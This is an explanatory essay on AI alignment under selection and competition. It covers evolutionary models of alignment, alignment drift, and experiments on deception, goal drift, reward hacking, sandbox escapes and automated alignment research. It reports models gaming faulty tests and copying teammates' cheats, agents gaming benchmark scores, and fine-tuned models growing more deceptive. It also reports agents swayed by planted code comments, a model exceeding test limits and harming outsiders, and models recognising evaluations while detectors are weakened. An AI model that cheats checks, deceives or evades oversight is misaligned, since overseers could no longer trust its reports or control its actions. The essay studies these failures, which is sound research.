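Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems could become dangerous in the way Hendrycks fears if they "go feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing for money and computing power. Human control over reproduction is a matter of degree. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system whose agents rewrite their own code, test the results and keep the successful changes. People can still decide whether to release what such a system produces,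 but they no longer choose every step.

### Alignment as insurance

If most AI systems descend from a few models, a single fault could disable a large share of them at once. In November 2026 the economist Andrew Lo and his colleague Chaoyi Zhao modelled this possibility in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. In their model, selection can favour alignment despite its disadvantages, even if no AI system cares about people.

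In the model, each lineage consists of many instances with equal computing power. In every generation, an aligned instance uses a fraction c of its resources to serve humans, while a self-directed instance uses all of its resources to replicate. Each lineage has a fixed proportion of aligned instances, f, which later generations inherit. Most generations are normal, but each has a probability p of a shock, such as a fault in the lineage's shared software or a failure of its power supply. After a shock, instances can survive only if humans restore them or the lineage can restore itself.

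In the simplest case, humans restore only aligned instances and the lineage cannot restore itself. A wholly self-directed lineage grows fastest in normal times but dies out at the first shock, while a wholly aligned one recovers best but grows slowest in every normal generation. Some mixture of alignment and self-direction does better than either alone.

Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth. If m is the number of copies a self-directed instance makes in a normal generation, and h is the number that humans restore for each aligned instance after a shock, this average is

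p ln(fh) + (1 − p) ln(m(1 − cf)).

Selection favours a lineage in which the fraction of aligned instances is f = p/c, where p is the probability of a shock in any generation and c is the share of an instance's resources that alignment uses. If shocks occur in 2% of generations and alignment uses 10% of an instance's resources, the favoured lineage has 20% aligned instances. In a normal generation, the whole lineage then uses 2% of its resources on alignment as insurance against shocks.

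This changes the result of the opening calculation. A self-directed rival starting at 1% of the population would gain about 2% per generation in normal times, so it would need about 228 generations to catch up. But one shock would destroy it, and the chance of 228 generations without a shock is only about 1%.

### When the insurance stops paying

Humans will sometimes restore the wrong instances, and AI systems may learn to restore themselves. Let q be the probability that humans restore an aligned instance after a shock, and 1 − q the probability that they restore a self-directed one. Let a be the lineage's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of the human capacity to restore it. As long as q is above one half, selection favours an aligned share of

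f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − q)/(2q − 1) − (1 − p)a/(2q − 1),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The first term is the value of alignment as insurance. The second subtracts for help that goes to self-directed instances by mistake, and the third for the lineage's ability to help itself.

With the same 2% chance of a shock and 10% penalty for alignment, the aligned share that selection favours falls from 20% to about 15% if humans target their help with 95% accuracy and the lineage cannot restore itself. At the same accuracy, the share falls to about 4% if the lineage has a tenth of the human capacity for restoration, and to zero if it has a little over 13%. Even perfect targeting cannot preserve any alignment once the lineage has about 20% of human capacity. If the lineage cannot restore itself, humans still need an accuracy above about 85% to preserve any alignment.

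AI systems' dependence on humans could stop protecting people before the systems match human abilities. They may also become less dependent without any new technology. If humans can restore only a fixed number of instances and the AI population grows tenfold, each instance gets a tenth as much help on average. If an instance's ability to restore itself was worth 2% as much as human help, it is now worth 20%, and the instance has almost no reason left to be aligned.

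A lineage might also devote resources to recovering from shocks, either by serving humans, who would then help it, or by building its own backup systems. In the model, it switches suddenly from serving humans to building backups once backups give more protection for the same resources. Selection then favours no alignment at all, although the lineage still devotes resources to recovery.

Rewards in normal times could prevent this. Suppose humans give the instances they favour extra resources worth a fraction B of normal output. Selection then favours complete alignment if (2q − 1)B is at least c. With 95% accuracy (q) and a 10% cost (c), a reward of about 11% is enough. This is the most hopeful result in the model because people already pay for useful services. But they would have to tell real benefits from apparent ones and keep paying for the real ones.

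Earlier, the same model showed that people who reward aligned AI may disappear if everyone else shares the benefits. They can do better by keeping some of the benefit for themselves, but only once there are enough of them. In the 2%-and-10% case, with no self-restoration or normal-time rewards, about 71% of people must target their rewards perfectly before selection favours any alignment. Below that level, targeting puts people at a disadvantage and brings no return, so it becomes even less common.

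This part of the model is a poor guide to the next few decades because it treats targeting as a trait that people pass on to their children. Companies and governments can change their policies much faster than human populations evolve. Institutions also have more ways to solve the free-rider problem than the people in the model do. For example, a government could pay inspectors from taxes, so that nobody would gain by leaving the work to others.

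Partial alignment may also not be enough. If self-directed AI activity harms people as much as aligned activity helps them, and AI's influence keeps growing without limit, more than half of AI activity must be aligned to avoid a net loss. The 20% share in the simplest case would be well below that threshold.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* draws 400,000 random combinations of assumptions to test how often selection would favour enough alignment. Selection does so in only 2.4% of the combinations without self-restoration or normal-time rewards, and in 36.4% with a 20% reward. These percentages are not probabilities of good outcomes, because nobody knows the realistic range for several of the quantities, especially the chance of a severe shared failure.

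The insurance result also depends on instances acting independently, so that a lineage can be partly aligned. But copies of the same model may often act alike. If every instance had to make the same choice in each generation, selection would favour either complete alignment or none. In the case above, even with perfect targeting, complete alignment would survive only if self-restoration were below about 0.6% of human capacity, instead of 20%, and with 95% accuracy it would not survive.

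Finally, the model defines alignment by behaviour. A system that serves people because this helps it spread counts as aligned, whatever its goal. If selection preserves the behaviour, people benefit while the incentives last, but they learn little about what the system would do if the incentives changed.

### What happens when controls end?

For now, people can restrict AI systems directly instead of waiting for shocks, by refusing to deploy systems they consider self-directed or by denying them computing power. In the model, these restrictions act as a penalty on replication, and a stronger penalty does not always help.

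Suppose alignment reduces the number of copies a system makes by 10%, pretending to be aligned by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. Suppose also that evaluators make mistakes 10% of the time. Aligned systems then outcompete the others only if the penalty for being judged misaligned removes between about 12% and 56% of a system's copies. Self-directed systems do better under a smaller penalty, while a larger one removes so many aligned copies by mistake that pretending becomes the better strategy. More accurate evaluation would widen the range because aligned systems would lose fewer copies to mistakes.

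Suppose the controls work but later end, and humans then help aligned and self-directed systems equally. Alignment is then only a disadvantage. If that disadvantage is 5% per generation and shocks are very rare, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems falls to 0.95^50, or about 7.7%, of its starting value after 50 generations. With six-month generations, that takes 25 years.

A population that began 99% aligned would decline more slowly at first, and would still be about 88% aligned after those 25 years. Aligned and unaligned systems would become equally common after about 90 generations, or 45 years. People might have plenty of time to notice the trend and respond, provided they could still tell which systems were aligned and had kept the power to favour them.

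Change can be much slower when humans keep favouring aligned systems. The paper simulates three populations after their controls end, with 50 AI generations to each human generation. On average, at least 87% of behaviour stays aligned during the first human generation, although the long-run shares are only 48%, 20% and 38%. The populations typically take between 600 and 2,200 AI generations to get close to those shares, because lineages with slightly different aligned shares grow at almost the same rate and selection between them is slow. A population that still looks aligned 25 years after controls end might therefore be far from its eventual state.

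These times assume that each lineage keeps the same behaviour while its numbers rise or fall. Systems that learn can change much faster. In their companion paper, Lo and Zhao compare three ways of adapting after the environment changes:

- In Darwinian evolution, lineages with fixed behaviour grow at different rates. This can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare.
- In Lamarckian evolution, systems learn from experience and pass on what they learn, so they don't have to wait for a rare lineage to spread.
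- In agent-directed evolution, systems also generate several variants of themselves, test them, and keep the best.

If learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest and Darwinian evolution is the slowest. Testing more variants always speeds up adaptation, but by less on hard problems. An AI system that could work out that it no longer benefited from serving people might stop doing so within a few generations, while selection alone would need hundreds. The same ability could make systems become aligned quickly if people rewarded alignment well.

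Fast adaptation also makes mistakes in evaluation more serious. If a system tests its variants against the wrong target, a wider search leads it to the wrong behaviour sooner, even as its measured performance improves. Selection on real outcomes may correct the error, but perhaps not for a long time. To use this speed safely, a developer therefore needs an independent check on what the system is improving at.

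### Could alignment drift without rivals?

Alignment might also wear away within one company's systems, without any competitor growing faster. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal call this the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. It holds that an aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment using fixed, unreliable measures. The modifications could be further training or memories that an agent builds up over months of work.

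The main reason to believe that selection could wear down alignment is a counting argument: there may be far more ways for a system to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned, so random changes would tend to lead towards secret misalignment. But this requires that an aligned system can become secretly misaligned without its performance dropping at any point, since training would otherwise push it back. It also requires that long training usually ends with a secretly misaligned system, wherever it began. No experiment appears to have tested these claims.

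Two toy models illustrate how drift might work. The first has a population of 10,000 agents, all aligned at the start. Each agent has its own probability of becoming misaligned at every step, and its misalignment would be either detectable or undetectable. Developers replace the misaligned agents they can detect with aligned ones, whose two traits come from the existing population. Misaligned agents that they can't detect stay in the population.

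In this model, alignment falls roughly with the logarithm of time. Agents that drift quickly tend to get caught early, so the remaining agents are increasingly slow to drift. After 10 steps, for example, most of them take more than 10 steps to drift. The population therefore loses about the same amount of alignment each time the number of steps doubles, whether from 10 to 20 or from 20 to 40. If each doubling lowered alignment by five percentage points, the first 1,024 steps would lower it by about 50 points, but the next 1,024 would lower it by only five more.

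A logarithmic decline in alignment can still do serious damage early on. Agents that hardly drifted soon took over when the starting population included many of them, and the decline slowed. When such agents were rare, undetectable misalignment had more time to accumulate before they took over. Developers would therefore want to find stable systems before deploying large numbers of agents, because selecting for stability afterwards may come too late.

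The second toy model represents gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, in which a computer repeatedly makes small changes that improve a score. The score rises with the AI's capability and with the reading from an alignment detector. That reading depends on the AI's actual alignment and on a bias that makes the detector overestimate it. Occasionally, training nudges the AI slightly towards misalignment.

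The detector weakens because training can improve its reading either by raising alignment or by raising the detector's bias. Suppose a fully aligned model slips by 10 percentage points. If alignment and bias affect the reading equally, training will restore it by raising each by five points. After ten such slips, the detector still shows 100%, but actual alignment has fallen to 50%.

Noise can weaken the detector even if nothing pushes the model towards misalignment. A noisy detector sometimes reports a problem in a perfectly aligned model. Training then reduces the false alarm by increasing the bias, so the detector may later miss a real problem.

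This need not happen if fooling the detector makes a model less capable. For example, a lie detector might rely on the same internal information that a model needs to write good code, so distorting that information would make the model a worse programmer. Adding a small penalty for detector bias kept alignment from falling to zero. A useful detector therefore has to catch misalignment today and be hard for a model to evade without becoming less capable.

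Clymer and colleagues guess that the Alignment Drift Hypothesis is false or that the drift is too slow to matter in practice, and they think the hypothesis is probably false for current AI agents. Most of the misbehaviour they have seen looks like models imitating characters in their training text or repeating habits that training rewarded, rather than pursuing secret goals they stumbled into. DeepSeek did not train its reasoning model R1-Zero to be honest or harmless, yet the model's written reasoning seemed mostly benign.

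They are less sure about future systems. Longer memories and more training could make drift faster, and more capable models may become better at hiding it. But developers could also assign more AI systems to improve methods for detecting drift. Many people also keep roughly the same values for a decade or more without anyone checking on them.

The paper also describes a small experiment in which researchers trained two models on ordinary instructions that neither rewarded nor punished alignment, then tested whether the models would choose illegal ways to gain or keep power. Llama 3 70B hardly changed. GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so, a pattern that the hypothesis does not predict and the researchers could not explain. Both models are now far behind the leading systems, and neither was building up memories over months of work, which is when the researchers imagine drift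 becoming a serious problem.

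## Have the goals of today's AI systems and developers shifted under pressure?

In Clymer and colleagues' experiment, training neither rewarded nor punished alignment. Other researchers have applied pressure directly, by training models to beat a rival, urging agents to abandon their instructions, or letting agents see a teammate cheat. Because these experiments measure behaviour, they can show that a model has started to act differently, but it is harder to tell whether its goals have changed.

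### Training models to win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for real political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 customers, voters or readers, who commented on both versions and chose one.

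El and Zou used rejection fine-tuning, which trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that produced it. In a variant they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another model, GPT-4o, compared the messages with the source material and flagged false or misleading ones.

The table gives the results for text feedback. "Contests won" is the trained model's success rate against its untrained version, so 50% would mean no improvement.

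| Setting | Model | Contests won | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product listing did not mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in their campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour slightly more often in their posts.

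Some of the study's best-known figures make the effect look larger than it was. El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. That 14% is a rise from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches, or about three more deceptive pitches in every thousand. The two figures also come from different training methods. Llama's 6.3-point gain came from rejection fine-tuning, which increased deception by only 5.7%. The headline election result also combines figures from different sources, pairing Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The social media result is the most worrying. It comes from a single model, Qwen, whose disinformation nearly tripled as its posts became more popular.

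Llama's disinformation on social media fell by more than a quarter while its posts became more popular, so competition does not always reward deception. The result may depend on what an audience likes and can check. The simulated customers saw only the pitches and could not discover that a product differed from its description, whereas real customers can return a disappointing watch case and leave a bad review. Real people did, however, prefer the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (about 56%) when El and Zou showed them pairs of sales pitches.

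This experiment is relevant to conversion because training on the outputs that won changed how the same model behaved. It is weaker evidence about goals, because Qwen may have learned only that specific details attract readers, without acquiring a new goal. El and Zou also mainly compare trained models with untrained ones, so the fine-tuning itself may have caused some of the change, regardless of what the audience preferred.

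### Pressure during use

Agents can also face pressure after training, from the messages and documents they read while working. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them to maximise profit. Emails and reports urged them to protect the environment instead, and the simulation made the two goals incompatible. The researchers scored drift from 0, when an agent invested only in stocks that served its assigned goal, to 1, when it invested only in stocks that served the other.

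GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, drifted. The newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed zero or near-zero drift through all 30 steps. Alone, this result would suggest that better models have largely solved the problem.

The researchers then had newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had managed for 30 steps and steered off course. Each new model could read everything GPT-4o-mini had done. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued off course and generally made the drift worse. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before acting usually recognised the correct goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

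Some of this looks more like poor management than a change in goals. In a related test, agents had to reduce emissions until they reached a threshold and then switch to maximising profit. Many put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the environmental stocks they already held. Clearer instructions to use the whole budget helped some models, especially GPT-5-mini.

In another test, closer to commercial pressure, each agent spent 15 steps maximising profit before the researchers changed its instructions to minimise emissions. News reports criticised the fund for earning less than its competitors. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once and kept to it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept seeking profit, but the reasoning version of Claude usually switched. The failures may have had little to do with competition, since these agents were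 also continuing a pattern from their own earlier work.

Menon and colleagues found less inherited drift in a simulated hospital emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Only Qwen3-235B still showed much drift after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. The simpler task may have made it easier for agents to notice and correct a predecessor's mistakes.

These results matter for plans that rely on replacing a faulty AI system with a better one. The replacement will often inherit the old system's files, notes and unfinished work, and may continue the old system's mistakes even if its own training was sound. This could help a changed goal pass to the new system. But drifting did not make any agent more successful or more numerous, so the experiment does not show that competition would favour drift.

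The assigned goals in these tests, like the "green" mandate described earlier, were only instructions, and agents that abandoned them may have been following goals they held more firmly. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* by giving three coding agents instructions that favoured one value over another. Each agent then worked through 12 programming requests, and the researchers repeated each test ten times. In some tests, the code contained comments urging the agent to break its instructions.

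In one test, agents were told to speed up a payment service by skipping repeated security checks, while comments in the code gave reasons to keep the checks. GPT-5 mini did not deliberately disobey at first, but by the ninth request it did in every run. It did not drift in the same way when its instructions favoured security and the comments favoured speed. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also broke instructions to export users' personal data once the comments included privacy warnings, but they almost never broke instructions to protect that data.

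These agents gave up speed and convenience, which usually help a product compete, for security and privacy. A simple theory of goal erosion would predict the opposite. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception. It had instructions to anonymise users' records, but after reading comments about the need for complete data, it sometimes exported them without doing so.

The goals an agent learns in training may therefore be more stable than the goals its users give it. This would be reassuring if the training had gone well, but it would also help attackers. Anyone who could add comments to the code could invent a security problem and persuade the agent to ignore a legitimate instruction. Saebo and colleagues tested only small projects and values related to safety, so agents may behave differently with other values, such as readability and performance.

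### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments on how agents influence one another. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade special code to pass the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem.

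When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents who had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in that record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. These figures are for GPT-5.6 Luna, which accounted for 16,129 of the 20,111 agents in the study.

A third of the agents in teams cheated even in the first round, when the record was empty and they had no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Of the 68 agents who worked alone and read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of the 68 agents in teams who did not read it and had an empty record.

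Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. Warnings worked better if they came early. After an honest teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the earlier cheat, compared with 82% if the record had marked it as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Each network started with one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

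Agents may have copied accepted cheats because they took acceptance as permission, or because the cheats showed how to pass a test that honest code could not. Both reasons probably played a part, since agents copied accepted cheats far more often than rejected ones but still copied many rejected ones.

The spread resembles conversion, but the agents were teammates, and those who refused to cheat did not lose resources or disappear. The change also seemed mostly temporary. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on another problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for agents who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents who worked on a second problem followed the rule.

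The models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stayed the same, so a company could undo much of the damage by starting fresh agents with clean records. This would be harder if the company had already trained its next model on the cheats.

One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. This shows that an agent can be capable of useful work without copying its teammates' successful cheats. It does not prove that Anthropic's models are generally more resistant, since Hu and colleagues (2026), as Vaid notes, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

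### Newer models that behave better

Anthropic's recent results suggest that competition between AI companies is not steadily making models' goals worse. If it were, newer models should tend to behave worse than older ones. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 was less likely than earlier models to break out of a sandbox, a restricted computing environment. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

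The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had also asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

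The improvement did not obviously make the new model less competitive. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that the models produced text up to 30% faster than the previous versions and would cost less. But customers want agents that do not take passwords without permission, so the improvement is little evidence about precautions that mainly protect outsiders.

The model may also have behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than its other recent models, and said that this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

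A low rate of misconduct is much less informative when a model usually suspects that it is being tested. In an extreme case, a model might suspect a test in 96% of scenarios and always behave well in those. If it misused credentials in 3.1% of all scenarios, it would have to be doing so in about 78% of the scenarios where it suspected nothing. There is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. The 96% and 3.1% come from different tests, and a model that suspects a test won't necessarily change its behaviour.

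Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its assessment the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. It kept the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2, and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

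### From thirty steps to many generations

A short test can easily miss a slow change. Menon and colleagues ran each stock-trading test ten times, so a 30-step test gave a model about 300 chances to abandon its goal. If a model had a 0.1% chance of doing so at each step, it would have about a 74% chance of keeping its goal through all 300 steps. Over the next 1,000 steps, it would have about a 63% chance of abandoning its goal at least once.

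It is risky to assume that a change seen in a short experiment will continue. El and Zou made only one pass through their training data. If Llama's deceptive sales pitches became 14% more common with each of ten passes, they would rise from 2.3% to about 8% of its pitches. They might also level off as customers became suspicious, or rise faster as the model found better ways to deceive. The experiment gives no reason to prefer any of these forecasts.

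None of these experiments tested replacement, since no agent earned money to pay for copies of itself and no model designed a successor. In the earlier example, self-directed systems with a 2% advantage needed 232 generations to become as common as aligned ones. Even a very large experiment on a single generation could miss an advantage that small.

None of these studies followed one model through a long series of modifications either, as a test of the Alignment Drift Hypothesis would require. Researchers would have to train several generations of models, let each generation influence the next, and check their goals with methods that the models could not recognise. They would also need a comparison group that went through the same training without competition, to tell whether competition had caused any change they found.

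### Promises that depend on competitors

Developers' goals are hard to test in a laboratory, but their published promises leave a record. OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety frameworks that describe the dangerous capabilities they look for and what they will do if a model has them. Both companies have made some of their promises depend on what competitors do.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if the risk that remained after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase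 the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed in a similar direction. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe. Under the broader exception in the October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the danger and urge the US government to regulate.

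In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause development unilaterally. Its new policy separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It still planned to delay development if it was leading the race and thought there was a significant risk of catastrophe.

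This last condition fits Dafoe's account of competitive pressure as a slope, since a clear leader can keep such a promise most easily. But companies are most likely to take risks in a close race, so a promise that applies only to a clear leader may not apply when it is most needed.

The companies say they still want AI to be safe but believe that acting alone would achieve little, which would make this a case of suppression. They may be sincere, and even right. A conditional promise can also be more honest than an absolute one that a company would break under pressure. A company that had come to care less about safety could give the same explanation. But if a company's goal is only suppressed, it should welcome rules that also bind its rivals, and it should keep supporting a joint slowdown when such rules become likely to pass.

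Even if each company's reasoning is sound, the combined result may be bad. Suppose three companies each promise strong safeguards unless a competitor weakens its own. If one careless company weakens its safeguards, the other two can then do the same without breaking their promises. OpenAI's condition that it would remain more protective limits how far its safeguards could fall, but a company could meet that condition and still end up with much weaker safeguards than it first promised.

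Some changes to the frameworks have other explanations. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it also stopped treating persuasion as a main risk category and said it would manage it through other policies. Anthropic lists changes in 2026 to its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Developers may revise a threshold because it was badly defined or they have learned more about the danger, and a revision may make it stricter.

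A promise can also become weaker without a change in wording if the company has to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger a risk category called Autonomy Threat Model 2. Mowshowitz disagreed, citing an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He complained that such decisions are ultimately "a function of vibes". This disagreement is not evidence that competition influenced Anthropic. But when the evidence is close and crossing a threshold would be expensive, a company under pressure has a reason to decide that its model has not crossed it, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether that affected the decision.

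## Does using AI to do alignment research depend on stable goals?

Developers might find it easier to keep their safety promises if safety research took less time. AI-assisted alignment aims to speed up the research by giving much of it to AI systems. People first align a system that does research about as well as they do. They then run many copies of it to look for ways to align a somewhat more capable system. People and AI systems check the new system, and if it passes, it takes over the research and helps align the next one.

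Under this plan, each AI system helps to train and judge the next, so nobody has to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, in a single step. But a fault in one system's goals could pass to later systems.

### From Superalignment to the "alignment MVP"

OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team that would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence step by step. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured so far and set a four-year deadline. In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike described the second stage as asking the automated researcher to figure out how to align superintelligence.

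OpenAI argued that the usual training methods depend on people judging what an AI system does, and that people cannot reliably judge systems much smarter than themselves. It therefore planned to have AI systems help people judge, and to automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the models. It also planned to deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods would detect them.

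The fullest defence of the plan is Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Carlsmith borrows Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for AI that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would count as an alignment MVP. So if people could solve the whole problem alone, they could also build an alignment MVP and finish sooner. An alignment MVP might also help them solve it if they could not do so alone, though Carlsmith accepts that even unlimited expert-level research might not be enough.

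AI is accelerating the research that makes AI more capable, so safety research will probably fall behind if it still depends on a small number of human experts.

Carlsmith expects the main difficulty to be telling good research from bad, and he thinks how hard this is depends on the type of research. Some work can be scored, for example by how often a model lies. Most science has no single score, but experiments can prove an idea wrong. In conceptual research, such as deciding whether an overall safety argument is sound, people can only think and argue, and they often still disagree afterward. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two types. He hopes that a large amount of automated experimental work would then produce better tools for judging the third, such as methods for reading a model's internal workings.

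He also considers AI systems that scheme, meaning they deliberately sabotage research or hide what they can do in order to gain power. In 2025, he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. If later models schemed, developers might still use them for research whose results people could check thoroughly, though he calls this very dangerous and says it should be temporary.

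### Anthropic's experiment with a weak teacher

Leike later moved to Anthropic, where he helped run one of the first serious tests of automated alignment research, published in April 2026. It concerned weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's judgments, a small-scale imitation of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a small model as the teacher and one about eight times larger as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. A training method scored 0 if the student was no better than its teacher, and 1 if it did as well as a student trained on the correct answers. For example, if the teacher was right 60% of the time and a student trained on the correct answers was right 80% of the time, a method whose student was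 right 70% of the time would score 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, with their combined time totaling about 800 hours. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, and their best method scored 0.97. The whole effort cost about $18,000.

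Some of that success may not carry over to other problems. The agents could submit unlimited attempts, which gave them many chances to fit their methods to the test. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding, but another good one failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

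The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, so they chose it and ignored the teacher. On coding problems, they ran the code. Some worked out the correct answers to test questions by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether their score rose. The researchers tried to block such tricks, but the agents found new ones.

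### Ten alignment failures

A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, followed in August 2026. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception, power seeking, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, and tested it with about half an hour of training on a single chip.

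Each method was scored on three to five tests by the share of the gap between the original model's behaviour and perfect behaviour that it closed. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They also kept one test secret for each problem and used Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI system invents new situations to draw out bad behaviour.

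For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's behaviour on the secret test. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further study also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven problems where experienced human researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one after an average of 6.4 hours of work. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help them.

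The comparison with people was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 attempts. Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average over several proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

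The corrections may also have made the models worse at following precise instructions. Scores fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, though no single drop was large enough to rule out chance. The check on general abilities would usually have missed a loss of up to about 11 points. If the losses are real, a developer in a close race would have a reason to leave out some of the corrections.

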